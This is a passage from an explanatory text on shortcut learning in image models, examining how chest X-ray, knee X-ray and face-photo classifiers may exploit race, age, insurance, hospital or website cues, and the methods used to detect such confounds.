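The network trained on photographs cannot have learned to extract race from X-rays, but its features predicted race as well as those of the disease models. Glocker and colleagues compare testing whether race can be recovered from a model's features to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. Failing to recover race would show that the model does not use it, but recovering it is very little evidence that the model does.

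Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease no better than the ordinary model, which suggests that race added little useful information, although the ordinary model might already have been using it. The features that varied most with disease differed from those that varied most with race. The model's scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were still shifted for Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but cautioned that their visual checks could miss weak associations. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes a later comparison of two models on 127,118 chest X-rays that did find significant differences between Asian and Black patients in the features related to disease detection.

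### Shortcut testing

To find out whether a model uses an attribute, researchers can change how strongly it encodes the attribute and see whether its errors change. Brown and colleagues call this shortcut testing. It has six steps:

1. Build a network whose shared layers feed two separate final layers, or *heads*. One head predicts the disease and the other predicts the attribute.
2. Multiply the attribute head's gradient by a chosen factor before it reaches the shared layers. A gradient is the direction in which to change a network's weights to reduce an error. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode the attribute more strongly, a negative one makes them encode it less, and zero gives an ordinary disease model.
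3. Train many such networks. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors with five random starting points each, for 125 networks.
4. Measure the encoding in each network by freezing the shared layers and training a new head to predict the attribute.
5. Measure how much each network's true and false positive rates vary with the attribute, and discard networks that diagnose poorly.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between encoding and unequal error rates.

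If a model uses race as a shortcut, its error rates should become more unequal across racial groups as it encodes race more strongly. Changing the strength of the encoding should have no consistent effect if the model doesn't use race.

In the table, positive numbers mean that stronger encoding went with more unequal errors. Brown and colleagues measured age encoding by the error in predicted age, so their published correlations for age have the opposite sign.

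| Diagnosis and attribute | Training data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, race | CheXpert as collected | 0.47 |
| Pleural effusion, age | As collected, 3-year age gap | 0.22 |
| Pleural effusion, age | Skewed, 11-year age gap | 0.67 |
| Pleural effusion, age | Balanced for age | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne, age | As collected, 19-year age gap | 0.18 (not significant) |

The effusion experiments show that the method works. The researchers strengthened or removed the link between age and diagnosis by dropping selected patients from the training data, and the test results changed as expected. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied with patients' age by an average of 1.6% per decade for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on skewed data.

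*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, the 2025 study of Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI mentioned in the first section, used a similar approach for race and sex, skewing the training data to create shortcuts. Such experiments show that a network will use race if the correlation is strong enough, but not that correlations in ordinary hospital data are that strong.

The result for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) comes from ordinary data and is the most direct evidence of a racial shortcut in chest X-ray models. Some of the altered networks diagnosed as accurately as the ordinary one and had more equal error rates, so any use the ordinary network made of race did not improve its diagnoses.

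But reversing the gradient for race may also remove other information that correlates with race, such as the view, and this could explain the more equal error rates. The test also indicates only whether a shortcut is present, not how much it affects patients. It may miss weak shortcuts too. The correlation of 0.22 for effusion was significant (p = 0.016), while the similar correlation of 0.18 for acne was not (p = 0.07), so the acne model may still have a weak age shortcut.

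### Stronger encoding and larger gaps

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared the encoding of demographics with errors on a much larger scale, using 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR. They measured how much the rate of missed disease differed between two groups. Among models that detected effusion, those that encoded race more strongly tended to have a larger gap between Black and White patients (correlation 0.71). Among models that decided whether an X-ray was free of abnormal findings, the corresponding correlation for age was 0.82. They concluded that the models use demographic shortcuts.

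Their evidence is less direct than the cardiomegaly experiment's because the models also differed in their training methods and settings, which can affect encoding and errors. But the two studies' findings agree, even though they examined different diagnoses at different hospitals.

Several correction methods almost closed the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of AUC. Some gave more weight to neglected groups, and others removed demographic information from the features. The corrections did not transfer reliably to other hospitals. For 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, Yang and colleagues compared each model's gap at the original hospital with its gap elsewhere. In five combinations, models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak.

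*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, notes that only two of the six X-ray collections record race, so the evidence about whether fairness between races transfers comes from a single pair of hospitals. It also found that picking the model that encoded the attribute least was, on average, the best way to get small gaps at a new hospital, better than picking the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, gave simpler advice to hospitals with enough data: "you should train models on your own data".

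Newer models also have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a model that learned from both images and text and can detect many diseases without specific training on each. The model missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients, and these gaps were larger than they were for board-certified radiologists. It also encoded much more information about race than the radiologists could detect.

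### Resampling the test set

A gap in error rates may come from differences between the patients rather than from the model. The dispute began when Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported racial gaps in *underdiagnosis*, or falsely declaring a patient healthy, in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. Glocker and colleagues found similar gaps. At a threshold where their models falsely declared 20% of all patients with a finding healthy, the rate for Black patients with a finding was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR.

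Black patients in these collections were also younger than White patients, by several years on average in CheXpert, and fewer of them had an effusion. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the original images to build new test sets in which the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and the same rate of disease. Underdiagnosis rates moved close to 20% for every group, and in CheXpert the gap disappeared.

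Matching disease rates cannot have caused much of this change. A false positive rate is calculated only among people without the label, so how common the label is affects it only through the choice of threshold. Most of the change probably came from matching ages. Younger patients may have milder disease, or models may treat signs of youth as signs of health, which would be an age shortcut. Resampling cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also does not help these patients, since a young Black patient whose disease is missed because of their age has still been underdiagnosed.

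The gap for effusion remained after resampling. The models detected a smaller share of effusions in Black patients and also produced fewer false positives for them. In CheXpert, the AUC was also lower for Black patients.

Glocker and colleagues then tested each model on the other hospital's patients. The gaps stayed largely the same, which the researchers took as a sign that the patients, rather than the models, were responsible. But effusion was less common among Black patients than White patients at both hospitals (33% against 41% in CheXpert, and 16% against 27% in MIMIC-CXR). A model trained at either hospital could have learned the same racial shortcut, which would have produced the same gap at the other hospital.

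### Equal AUCs with unequal error rates

Lotfinia and colleagues examined whether models rank images less accurately for some groups, or only make different errors between groups at a shared threshold. They used nine publicly available networks to turn X-rays into features, then trained a simple classifier on each network's features for each of 13 findings, which gave 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of positive cases in a validation set.

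When patients from all hospitals were combined, AUC differed significantly between racial groups in 40 models. Within each of the two hospitals that record race, it did not differ significantly in any model. The combined result was misleading because the hospitals had different racial mixes. For example, all the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

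False positive rates did differ between groups within hospitals, significantly so in 107 models in MIMIC-CXR and 54 in CheXpert. In the median model, the groups with the highest and lowest rates were 12 percentage points apart in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert. Chance alone would produce gaps of about 4 and 3 points, respectively, because the difference between the highest and lowest rates is never negative.

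Two groups can have equal AUCs but unequal error rates if all of one group's scores are shifted upwards. In this example, each group has five patients without a disease and five with it, and Group 2's scores are all 10 points higher. The model flags anyone who scores at least 45.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores without the disease | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 |
| Scores with the disease | 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 | 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 |
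| AUC | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of disease detected | 80% | 100% |

Adding 10 to everyone's score does not change the patients' order, so the AUC stays the same, but it moves one healthy patient and one sick patient in Group 2 over the threshold. Raising that group's threshold to 55 would make the error rates equal without retraining.

The real models often followed this pattern, so a low false positive rate did not show that a model served a group well. In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the fewest false positives also had the lowest detection rate in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among patients under 40 in that dataset, the median model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' images without the finding, compared with 28% for White patients. But it detected the finding in 50% of Hispanic patients' images that showed it, compared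 with 70% for White patients.

The lack of significant AUC differences does not show that the AUCs are equal, as Lotfinia and colleagues stress. The median gap in MIMIC-CXR was 0.060, and a typical test could not reliably detect a gap below about 0.082. When the researchers degraded one group's scores enough to create a median gap of 0.078, the test detected it only 64% of the time, so the tests could have missed a moderate racial difference in ranking.

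### Why equal AUCs do not rule out a shortcut

The models could still be using race even if the AUCs were exactly equal. A model that detects race and uses it as evidence of disease will raise the score of everyone in one group, and an AUC calculated within that group cannot show this.

Model C from the first section, which combines a real signal with the group, shows the same pattern as the X-ray models. A simple demographic shortcut would produce equal AUCs across groups, and Model C's AUC is 0.70 among both advantaged and disadvantaged children. But it wrongly predicts "high" for 65% of the advantaged low scorers and 15% of the disadvantaged ones, and correctly predicts "high" for 85% of the advantaged high scorers and 35% of the disadvantaged ones.

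Unequal false positive rates can arise without a shortcut. Patients without a given finding may have other illnesses that look similar on an X-ray, and these may be more common or more severe in one group. Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients from the same hospital and age band whose X-rays were taken from the same view. The racial gap was still significant in 88 of the 117 models, so those three factors do not explain all of it, but the researchers could not match patients by severity of illness. Errors in the labels could also contribute. The researchers counted a finding as absent if the label was "not mentioned", so some false positives may be real findings that nobody recorded, and these could be more common in one group.

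Two further experiments in the study suggest that race may not explain the gap. The median gap was almost identical with features from a network with random weights (9.3 points) and from the nine public networks (9.2 points). The gap was also no smaller when the researchers pretrained their own networks on equal numbers of images from each racial group (9.6 points, compared with 8.9 for networks trained on the natural mix).

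Neither result excludes a shortcut. Glocker and colleagues had recovered race from random features with an AUC of about 0.7, so a classifier using such features could rely on race. Balancing the number of images from each group does not equalize their disease rates, so race could still help predict disease. The balancing also applied only to the networks that produced the features. The classifiers that made the diagnoses learned from the ordinary data, which retained any correlation between race and disease.

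A more informative experiment would be to train the classifiers on data in which each finding is equally common in every racial group, then check whether the gap disappears. Researchers could also compare the direction of the gap across the 13 findings. If the models use race as a stand-in for disease rates, they should produce more false positives for a finding in the group where it is more common in the training data.

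Effusion fits this prediction. It is less common among Black patients at both hospitals, and even after resampling, the models produced fewer false alarms for Black patients and detected fewer of their effusions. Yang and colleagues found larger racial gaps for the same diagnosis in models that encoded race more strongly. These results and the cardiomegaly result make it likely that some chest X-ray models use race to some extent. The evidence is much weaker for most of the other findings, and no study has measured how much of a model's overall accuracy comes from race.

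### When race carries real information about risk

If a disease really is more common in one group, a model that accounts for this may give better estimates. Suppose the signs in an X-ray triple the odds of an effusion. With the MIMIC-CXR rates, a White patient's odds rise from 27:73 to 81:73, a probability of 53%. A Black patient's odds rise from 16:84 to 48:84 with the same signs, a probability of 36%. If those rates are accurate and apply to these patients, both estimates are correct, and a model that ignored race would overestimate the risk for Black patients and underestimate it for White patients.

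At a 50% threshold, however, the model would flag the White patient but not the Black patient. More Black patients with an effusion would then go undetected, and the fairness studies count this kind of gap against a model. When disease rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot have both accurate probabilities for each group and equal error rates across groups. Yang and colleagues found this conflict in models that predicted whether an X-ray was free of findings. Models with smaller racial gaps in error rates tended to have larger racial gaps in the accuracy of their predicted probabilities (a correlation of −0.64).

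Brown and colleagues therefore define shortcut learning more narrowly. A model's use of an attribute counts as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The cardiomegaly model meets that definition, since fairer versions were equally accurate. The use of age in the skewed effusion data is harder to classify, because halving the unfairness slightly reduced accuracy. Anyone applying the definition must decide how much improvement is "considerable". Whether a model meets the definition also depends on where it is tested, because using an attribute can improve performance at one hospital and reduce it at another.

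That last problem is more serious for race than for age or sex. Skin colour directly affects the risk of melanoma, and ageing affects many organs in similar ways everywhere. But Yang and colleagues point out that in the chest X-ray tasks, race may affect disease only indirectly, for example through socioeconomic status, and that the link may vary between places and over time. They suggest matching a model's reliance on an attribute to its true causal effect, and leaving decisions about such proxies to those who deploy the model. Few hospitals know that causal effect. If race is a proxy for smoking or delayed treatment, recording those directly would give the model information that is more accurate for each patient and more likely to remain predictive at other hospitals.

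## Insurance type and diet predicted from X-rays

If race predicts disease partly because it is a proxy for poverty, a model might also detect poverty directly from an X-ray. Hospital records rarely include income, so researchers often use insurance type instead. In the United States, Medicaid covers people with low incomes, Medicare covers nearly everyone aged 65 or older and some younger people with disabilities, and most private insurance comes through a job.

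### Age as a route to insurance type

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained a network to identify Medicaid patients from the images in MIMIC-CXR, and it reached an AUC of 0.70. They got the same AUC by ranking patients by age alone.

Age predicts insurance type this well because most older patients have Medicare, so few are recorded as having Medicaid. A network could therefore estimate each patient's age and rate younger patients as more likely to have Medicaid. Another of the team's networks predicted whether MIMIC-CXR patients were 60 or over with an AUC of 0.90. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, highlighted bone edges and joints for both age and insurance. This doesn't prove that the insurance network relied on age, but age alone could explain its score. Measuring the AUC among patients of similar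 age would have been a more direct test.

### Training on deliberately skewed data

Jabbour and colleagues also asked whether a network would use such attributes when diagnosing disease. They built training sets in which the diagnosis matched an attribute exactly, so that, for example, all patients with the disease were of one sex and all patients without it were of the other. They tested the networks on patients whose diagnosis was unrelated to any of the attributes, and compared them with networks trained on a similar number of unskewed images. The table gives the AUCs for the sex experiment.

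| Patients | Diagnosis | Unskewed training data | Skewed training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure patients at one hospital | Heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Skewing the training data by Medicaid status also lowered the AUC for pneumonia, though not to chance. Age may again explain the drop. If all the pneumonia patients in the training data have Medicaid, they will tend to be younger than the rest, and a network that learned to predict pneumonia from age would do badly on test patients in whom the two were unrelated.

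Ordinary hospital data are never this skewed. The experiment also led to a simple remedy. The researchers first trained a network to detect pneumonia in data without the skew, then retrained only its last layer on the skewed heart failure data. When the skew was by age, this raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84. The method requires data on a related diagnosis without the same skew.

### Normal X-rays from patients under 65

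Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, dealt with the age problem by excluding everyone aged 65 or over. They also excluded images with an abnormal finding or a medical device, which left 36,255 frontal X-rays from the Boston hospital. Three networks had to distinguish private insurance from public insurance (Medicaid and Medicare combined), and their AUCs were 0.70, 0.67 and 0.62. The researchers repeated the experiment with 6,261 images from Stanford. The table shows the best network's results.

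| Information and patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| X-rays, Boston | 0.701 |
| X-rays, Boston, White patients only | 0.695 |
| X-rays, Stanford | 0.683 |
| X-rays, Stanford, White patients only | 0.654 |
| Age group, race and sex, without an image (best of five models) | 0.591 |
| X-rays, Boston, random labels | 0.506 |

A network trained only on White patients cannot learn to use race as a shortcut, and in Boston its AUC was almost the same as that of the network trained on all patients. Race is therefore not the main source of the signal. The drop was larger at Stanford, but this could easily be chance, since the test set had only a few hundred images. The White-only network also had half as much training data, which could explain some of the drop.

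The 0.591 is a less convincing limit on what demographics could contribute. Chen and colleagues recorded age in only three bands (1–39, 40–49 and 50–64). The share of images from privately insured patients fell from 43% in the youngest band to 36% in the oldest, and age band alone gives an AUC of about 0.53. But a network can estimate age more finely, and insurance may vary considerably within a band. For example, people can still be on a parent's plan at 25 but not at 30. Giving the comparison models each patient's exact age would have been a fairer test.

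In the random-label control, the researchers assigned "public" or "private" to each image by chance and retrained the networks. The AUC fell to about 0.5, which rules out a fault in the procedure that would produce a good score with any labels. The control does not rule out a confound, because random labels are unrelated to age, illness and scanner as well as to insurance. It also could not have revealed a network that recognised individual patients, since two images of the same person could receive different labels. The researchers prevented that problem by never putting the same patient in both the training and test data.

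### Whether the signal is social

Chen and colleagues suggest that the networks may detect traces of equipment and care, but argue that part of the signal probably comes from the effects of nutrition, stress and illness on the patient's body. Their main reason is that the best results came from a single hospital, where differences between hospitals cannot help. But one hospital has many scanners and departments, and the hip X-ray models from New York identified the scanner almost perfectly. The Boston networks also had nearly six times as many training images as the Stanford ones, which is enough to explain their higher scores.

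The study mixed standard images with front-to-back ones, which are more common among sicker patients. If publicly insured patients had more front-to-back images, the view would help to predict insurance. The view alone could not predict it well enough, because an AUC of 0.70 would require the share of front-to-back images to differ by 40 percentage points between the two groups. But four independent cues that each give an AUC of 0.60 would together give about 0.69, if their values are normally distributed. View, scanner, exact age and body build could be four such cues.

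Illness is also a possible cue, even in X-rays labeled "no finding". Software extracted these labels from radiologists' reports, so they describe what the report mentioned, not the patient's general health. A patient with diabetes or severe obesity can have a normal chest X-ray. The Boston patients also came to an emergency department, and *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) notes that 61,856 of the 65,379 patients in the collection have linked emergency records, which include temperature, heart rate and blood pressure on arrival. Researchers could use these to match patients on how ill they were.

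Disability is harder to separate from insurance because it partly determines who is in the public group. Most people under 65 who have Medicare qualify through a long-term disability, and others through kidney failure. A network that detected weak bones or wasted muscles could identify some of these patients even if they had never been poor. Ill health can also make people lose their jobs, and with them their private insurance. In that case, adjusting for illness would remove a confounder, but if poverty had caused the illness, the adjustment would remove a mediator. Comparing only Medicaid with private insurance would at least exclude the Medicare patients.

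The researchers also tried to locate the signal in the image. Blanking out any one of nine squares barely lowered the AUC of the network they used for this test (0.651 to 0.667, compared with 0.668 for the full image). When the network saw only one square, the AUC was between 0.592 and 0.638, and the top left corner gave the best result. The researchers consider this pattern unlikely to come from tubes or leads and suggest bone density or soft tissue instead. But it could also come from the scanner's exposure settings, which affect the whole image, or from the view, which the position of the shoulder blade in the upper corners helps to reveal.

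Training a network in Boston and testing it at Stanford would better separate signs in the body from differences in equipment. Signs of hardship in bone or muscle should be much the same in both cities, while differences between one hospital's scanners should be of little use for prediction at the other. Chen and colleagues instead trained and tested separately at each hospital. Their results are good evidence that normal chest X-rays carry some information about insurance and that most of it does not come from race, but they do not show that the information is about poverty. The preprint's abstract described the networks as learning "socioeconomic segregation itself". The published version changes "segregation" to "signals", but this still claims more than the evidence supports.

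The study acknowledges that it also does not show that diagnostic models use insurance as a shortcut. All the images were normal, so there was no disease to predict. Researchers could test for this by applying the shortcut testing that Brown and colleagues used for race to insurance.

### Refried beans, beer and knees

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling chose even less plausible targets in a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*. They used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study, to predict whether people avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

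The images came from several clinical centres. An earlier paper from the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), used a network to identify the centre from a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy, and found that patients' demographics and outcomes differed considerably between centres. If people in one city eat more refried beans than people in another, a network that recognises the centre can predict diet to some extent.

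Dartmouth Health's announcement, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, reports that attempts to eliminate the effects of equipment and site were "only marginally successful", because the models learned other patterns. They could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill describes the problem as going "beyond bias from clues of race or gender". Sex and ethnicity could still have contributed, since men drink more beer than women on average, knee size differs between the sexes, and refried beans are more common in some cuisines than others.

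The correlations were real, but they depended on where and when the images were taken and who the patients were. In a passage quoted by Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, Hill, Koback and Schilling deny both that the predictions are "mere chance" and that the models had uncovered a hidden truth about beans or beer. The results could easily be misread as noise, however. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a paper on the language people use about AI, cites the beans result just after warning that networks can find chance associations even in random numbers.

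An implausible target is therefore a useful negative control. Before claiming that an image reveals a trait, researchers can train the same kind of model on the same images to predict something the images should not reveal. The score shows roughly how well the model can predict from confounds alone. Jabbour and colleagues' data include such a control for insurance. Their network predicted whether MIMIC-CXR patients were married with an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.58 for age alone. Marriage has no known sign on a chest X-ray, so an AUC of 0.70 for insurance is not very impressive. The comparison is rough because the marriage test included patients over 65.

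The control is informative only if the implausible target correlates with the confounds about as strongly as the real target does. Suppose the real target has a correlation of 0.40 with hospital site and the control has 0.10. A model that recognises the site perfectly, and nothing else, would then correlate 0.40 with the real target and 0.10 with the control. Comparing the two results would make the model look much better than it is. Random labels are the extreme case because their correlation with the confounds is zero. Researchers can also misjudge which targets are implausible. Heavy beer drinking can affect body weight, which might be visible in a knee X-ray, and few radiologists expected race to be detectable in an X-ray.

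### Auditing a dataset before training

Researchers can also look for likely shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-AUDIT, a method from a team at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores, one for each of the two conditions for a shortcut in the first section.

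*Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between them:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Half of the 1,000 children in the first section score high, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing a child's group changes the odds of a high score to 70:30 or 30:70, which leaves 0.88 bits. The utility of group is therefore 0.12.

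*Detectability* measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. The audit uses cross-validation to train a network to predict the attribute, then calculates the mutual information between the predicted and true values. If a disease changes how the image looks, a network might guess the attribute by recognising the disease. The audit avoids this by training separate networks for patients with and without the disease. It does not split the data when the input and attribute both affect the label, because the label is then a collider.

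Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignancy as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

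The three riskiest attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient, even though the researchers resized all the images to the same dimensions. Image size is probably a proxy for the camera or clinic. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), which reported the method's publication in *npj Digital Medicine*, gives the example of a clinic for high-risk patients and a general dermatology practice. If they use different cameras, the camera will help to predict cancer.

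A test of detectability alone would have ranked skin colour well above age. But skin colour had zero utility, meaning it did not help to predict malignancy in this collection, so a model had no shortcut to learn from it. A model could still be more accurate for some skin colours than for others.

To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and made it correlate with the label as strongly as the real attributes did. When they trained models on these images and tested them with the correlation reversed, the AUC dropped by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the mark was perfectly detectable and real correlations seldom reverse completely.

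The audit cannot distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate risk factor such as age, and it can score only recorded attributes. It scores them one at a time, so several weak cues that are harmful in combination may all receive low scores. A low score for race can also be misleading. In medical notes from Johns Hopkins, the audit found that clinical specialty was more closely related to two of three kinds of stigmatising language than race or sex was. But about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat Black and White patients differently.

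## Political views and sexual orientation predicted from faces

A face shows a person's sex, approximate age and often race, so any model that predicts a trait from faces has an obvious demographic shortcut. In studies of political views, however, most of the accuracy remained after researchers held those three attributes constant. The dispute is now about other possible shortcuts, such as glasses, make-up, camera angle and the website a photograph came from.

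### Pairs of the same age, sex and ethnicity

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used the profile photographs of 1,085,795 people on Facebook and a dating website. A network built to recognise individuals turned each face into 2,048 numbers, and a logistic regression used these to predict whether the person was liberal or conservative. The samples excluded centrists and people without a clear answer, who together made up about half of the dating site's users. Excluding them made the task easier than predicting a random person's views.

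Kosinski reported the AUC as the percentage of liberal–conservative pairs that the model got right. People get about 55% right.

| Sample | All pairs | Pairs of the same age, sex and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Dating site, United States | 72% | 68% |
| Dating site, Canada | 71% | 68% |
| Dating site, United Kingdom | 70% | 65% |
| Facebook, United States | 73% | 71% |

Kosinski controlled for demographics by counting only pairs of the same sex and ethnicity whose ages were within a year. This amounts to a stratified analysis with very narrow strata, so a model that detected only those attributes would score about 50%. The matched test sets for hip fractures and coughs discarded most people, but this method can use one person in many pairs.

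Accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points, to 68% (69% in the abstract). A large drop was unlikely because the three attributes predicted politics only weakly in these samples. Among American dating-site users, 72% of liberals and 60% of conservatives were women, so sex alone gives an AUC of only 0.56. Being white gives an AUC of 0.54. These attributes therefore cannot explain most of the model's accuracy, but the small drop is not evidence about confounds that Kosinski did not match on, such as education, income, religion and place of residence.

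The matching also relied on software that estimated age, sex and ethnicity from the photographs. The software used four ethnic categories, none of them Hispanic, and its labels matched a human assistant's on 88% of the images they both labelled. Kosinski repeated the Facebook test with self-reported age and sex and the assistant's ethnicity labels, and again got 71%, so errors in the software's labels probably had little effect on the result.

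Kosinski then tested how well some visible features predicted politics in the Facebook sample. Head angle alone gave 58% accuracy, facial expression 57%, and glasses and facial hair 51–52% each. Together they reached 59%, compared with 73% for the network. But he did not test make-up, hairstyle, lighting or image quality, and he accepts that better measures of such features "could fully account for the predictability". Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, pointed out that nobody had yet used heat maps to find which parts of a photograph such models rely on, so it was uncertain whether the face itself mattered.

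### Expressionless faces in a laboratory

In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) removed most of these cues before taking the photographs. They recruited 596 people at a private American university, most around 20 years old, and analysed the 591 who had given their age, sex and political views. The participants put on black T-shirts, took off their jewellery, shaved, wiped off their make-up and pulled back their hair, then looked straight into the camera with a neutral expression.

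Participants also answered five questions about their voting and political attitudes. The researchers regressed age, sex and ethnicity out of the combined score and trained a linear model to predict the remainder from the face. The out-of-sample correlation was 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance. Demographics alone predicted the unadjusted score with a correlation of 0.23, and adding the face raised this to 0.31. Ethnicity was coded only as "white" or "not white", but the face model also reached 0.22 among the 436 participants whom three assistants all labelled white.

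A correlation of 0.22 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63, lower than the 0.68 for matched pairs of online photos. The difference does not isolate the effect of self-presentation, because the laboratory model was trained on hundreds of people and the online models on tens or hundreds of thousands.

The abstract reports that human raters did about as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21. That figure comes from averaging 11 raters' guesses for each of the 145 faces with enough ratings. A single rater's guesses had a correlation of 0.02, indistinguishable from chance. The researchers tried every number of raters from 1 to 15, and 0.21 was the highest correlation. With 13 raters, the correlation was 0.02 again, though for only 59 faces. This is weak evidence that people can see the signal.

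The algorithm's result is more convincing because it transferred to very different photographs, which a quirk of the laboratory's procedure is unlikely to explain. A version trained on the white participants predicted from official portraits whether 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians belonged to a left- or right-leaning party, with a correlation of 0.13. It worked for men and women, and for Black and white politicians. The only clear difference the researchers could identify was that conservatives tended to have larger lower faces, and lower-face size alone correlated with political orientation at 0.11.

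The study therefore supports a weak link between politics and fairly stable features of the face, but does not establish what causes it. Kosinski and colleagues name socioeconomic status as one possible common cause, along with genes and hormones, but did not control for it. Wealthier families can more easily afford orthodontic treatment, which can change the shape of the lower face, and a family's wealth may influence a student's politics. White Americans of different ancestries may also differ slightly in both facial shape and voting.

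### Glasses, make-up and camera angle

The dispute over self-presentation began with a 2018 study of sexual orientation by Wang and Kosinski, who trained a model on 35,326 photographs of white users of an American dating site. The model's AUC for telling gay from straight people was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, rising to 0.91 and 0.83 with five photographs per person. They linked the result to a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

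Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, proposed that the model was detecting how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians did, gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people, and young straight men were more likely to have beards or moustaches than young gay men. When the task was to tell a lesbian from a straight woman, guessing that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight was 63% accurate. Using seven questions about appearance and outdoor work raised the accuracy to 70%, close to the model's 71%.

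This shows that self-presentation could explain the network's score for women, but it doesn't show that the network used self-presentation. The critics gave no comparable figure for men, for whom the network scored higher.

They also suggested that camera angle could explain the apparent differences in face shape. Photographing a face from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and they thought straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below and straight women from above. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, found little support for this in a new set of dating photographs, where the camera's vertical angle correlated with sexual orientation at only 0.10 among women and 0.03 among men. But Leuner excluded photographs taken at steep angles, so the link may be stronger in ordinary profile pictures.

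### A replication with 25 coloured squares

Leuner trained several models on 20,910 photographs. One used only the positions of points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes. Another used photographs blurred to a 5 × 5 grid of coloured squares, which hides the shape of the facial features. The table gives the AUCs for a single photograph, with earlier results for comparison.

| Information | Men | Women |
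|---|---|---|
| Photograph, Wang and Kosinski's network | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Photograph, human judges in their study | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Photograph, Leuner's network | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Positions of facial points, Leuner | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 25 coloured squares, Leuner | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The blurred photographs are a useful negative control for claims about facial structure. They predicted sexual orientation as well as the facial points did, so brightness and colour carried a good deal of information. In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang (2022) masked all but a thin border of background in each photograph. The border still predicted orientation better than chance, as did three numbers, one for the brightness of each colour channel.

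Leuner also tested two of the critics' suggestions, facial hair and glasses. When equal numbers of gay and straight men had facial hair, the AUC was 0.67, almost unchanged, and balancing glasses gave the same result. Neither feature can be the main explanation for the model's performance on men.

The websites are a more serious problem. All the straight users came from one general dating site, but about 90% of the gay men's photographs that Leuner downloaded, and 93% of the gay women's, came from two sites for gay users. If the final dataset had similar proportions, a network that recognised only the website, but did so perfectly, would have an AUC of about 0.95. The real scores were much lower, but even partial recognition could account for them. Leuner notes that sites may compress images differently and that a model could easily detect the traces. This would be the same kind of shortcut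 that the pneumonia classifier took when it recognised hospitals.

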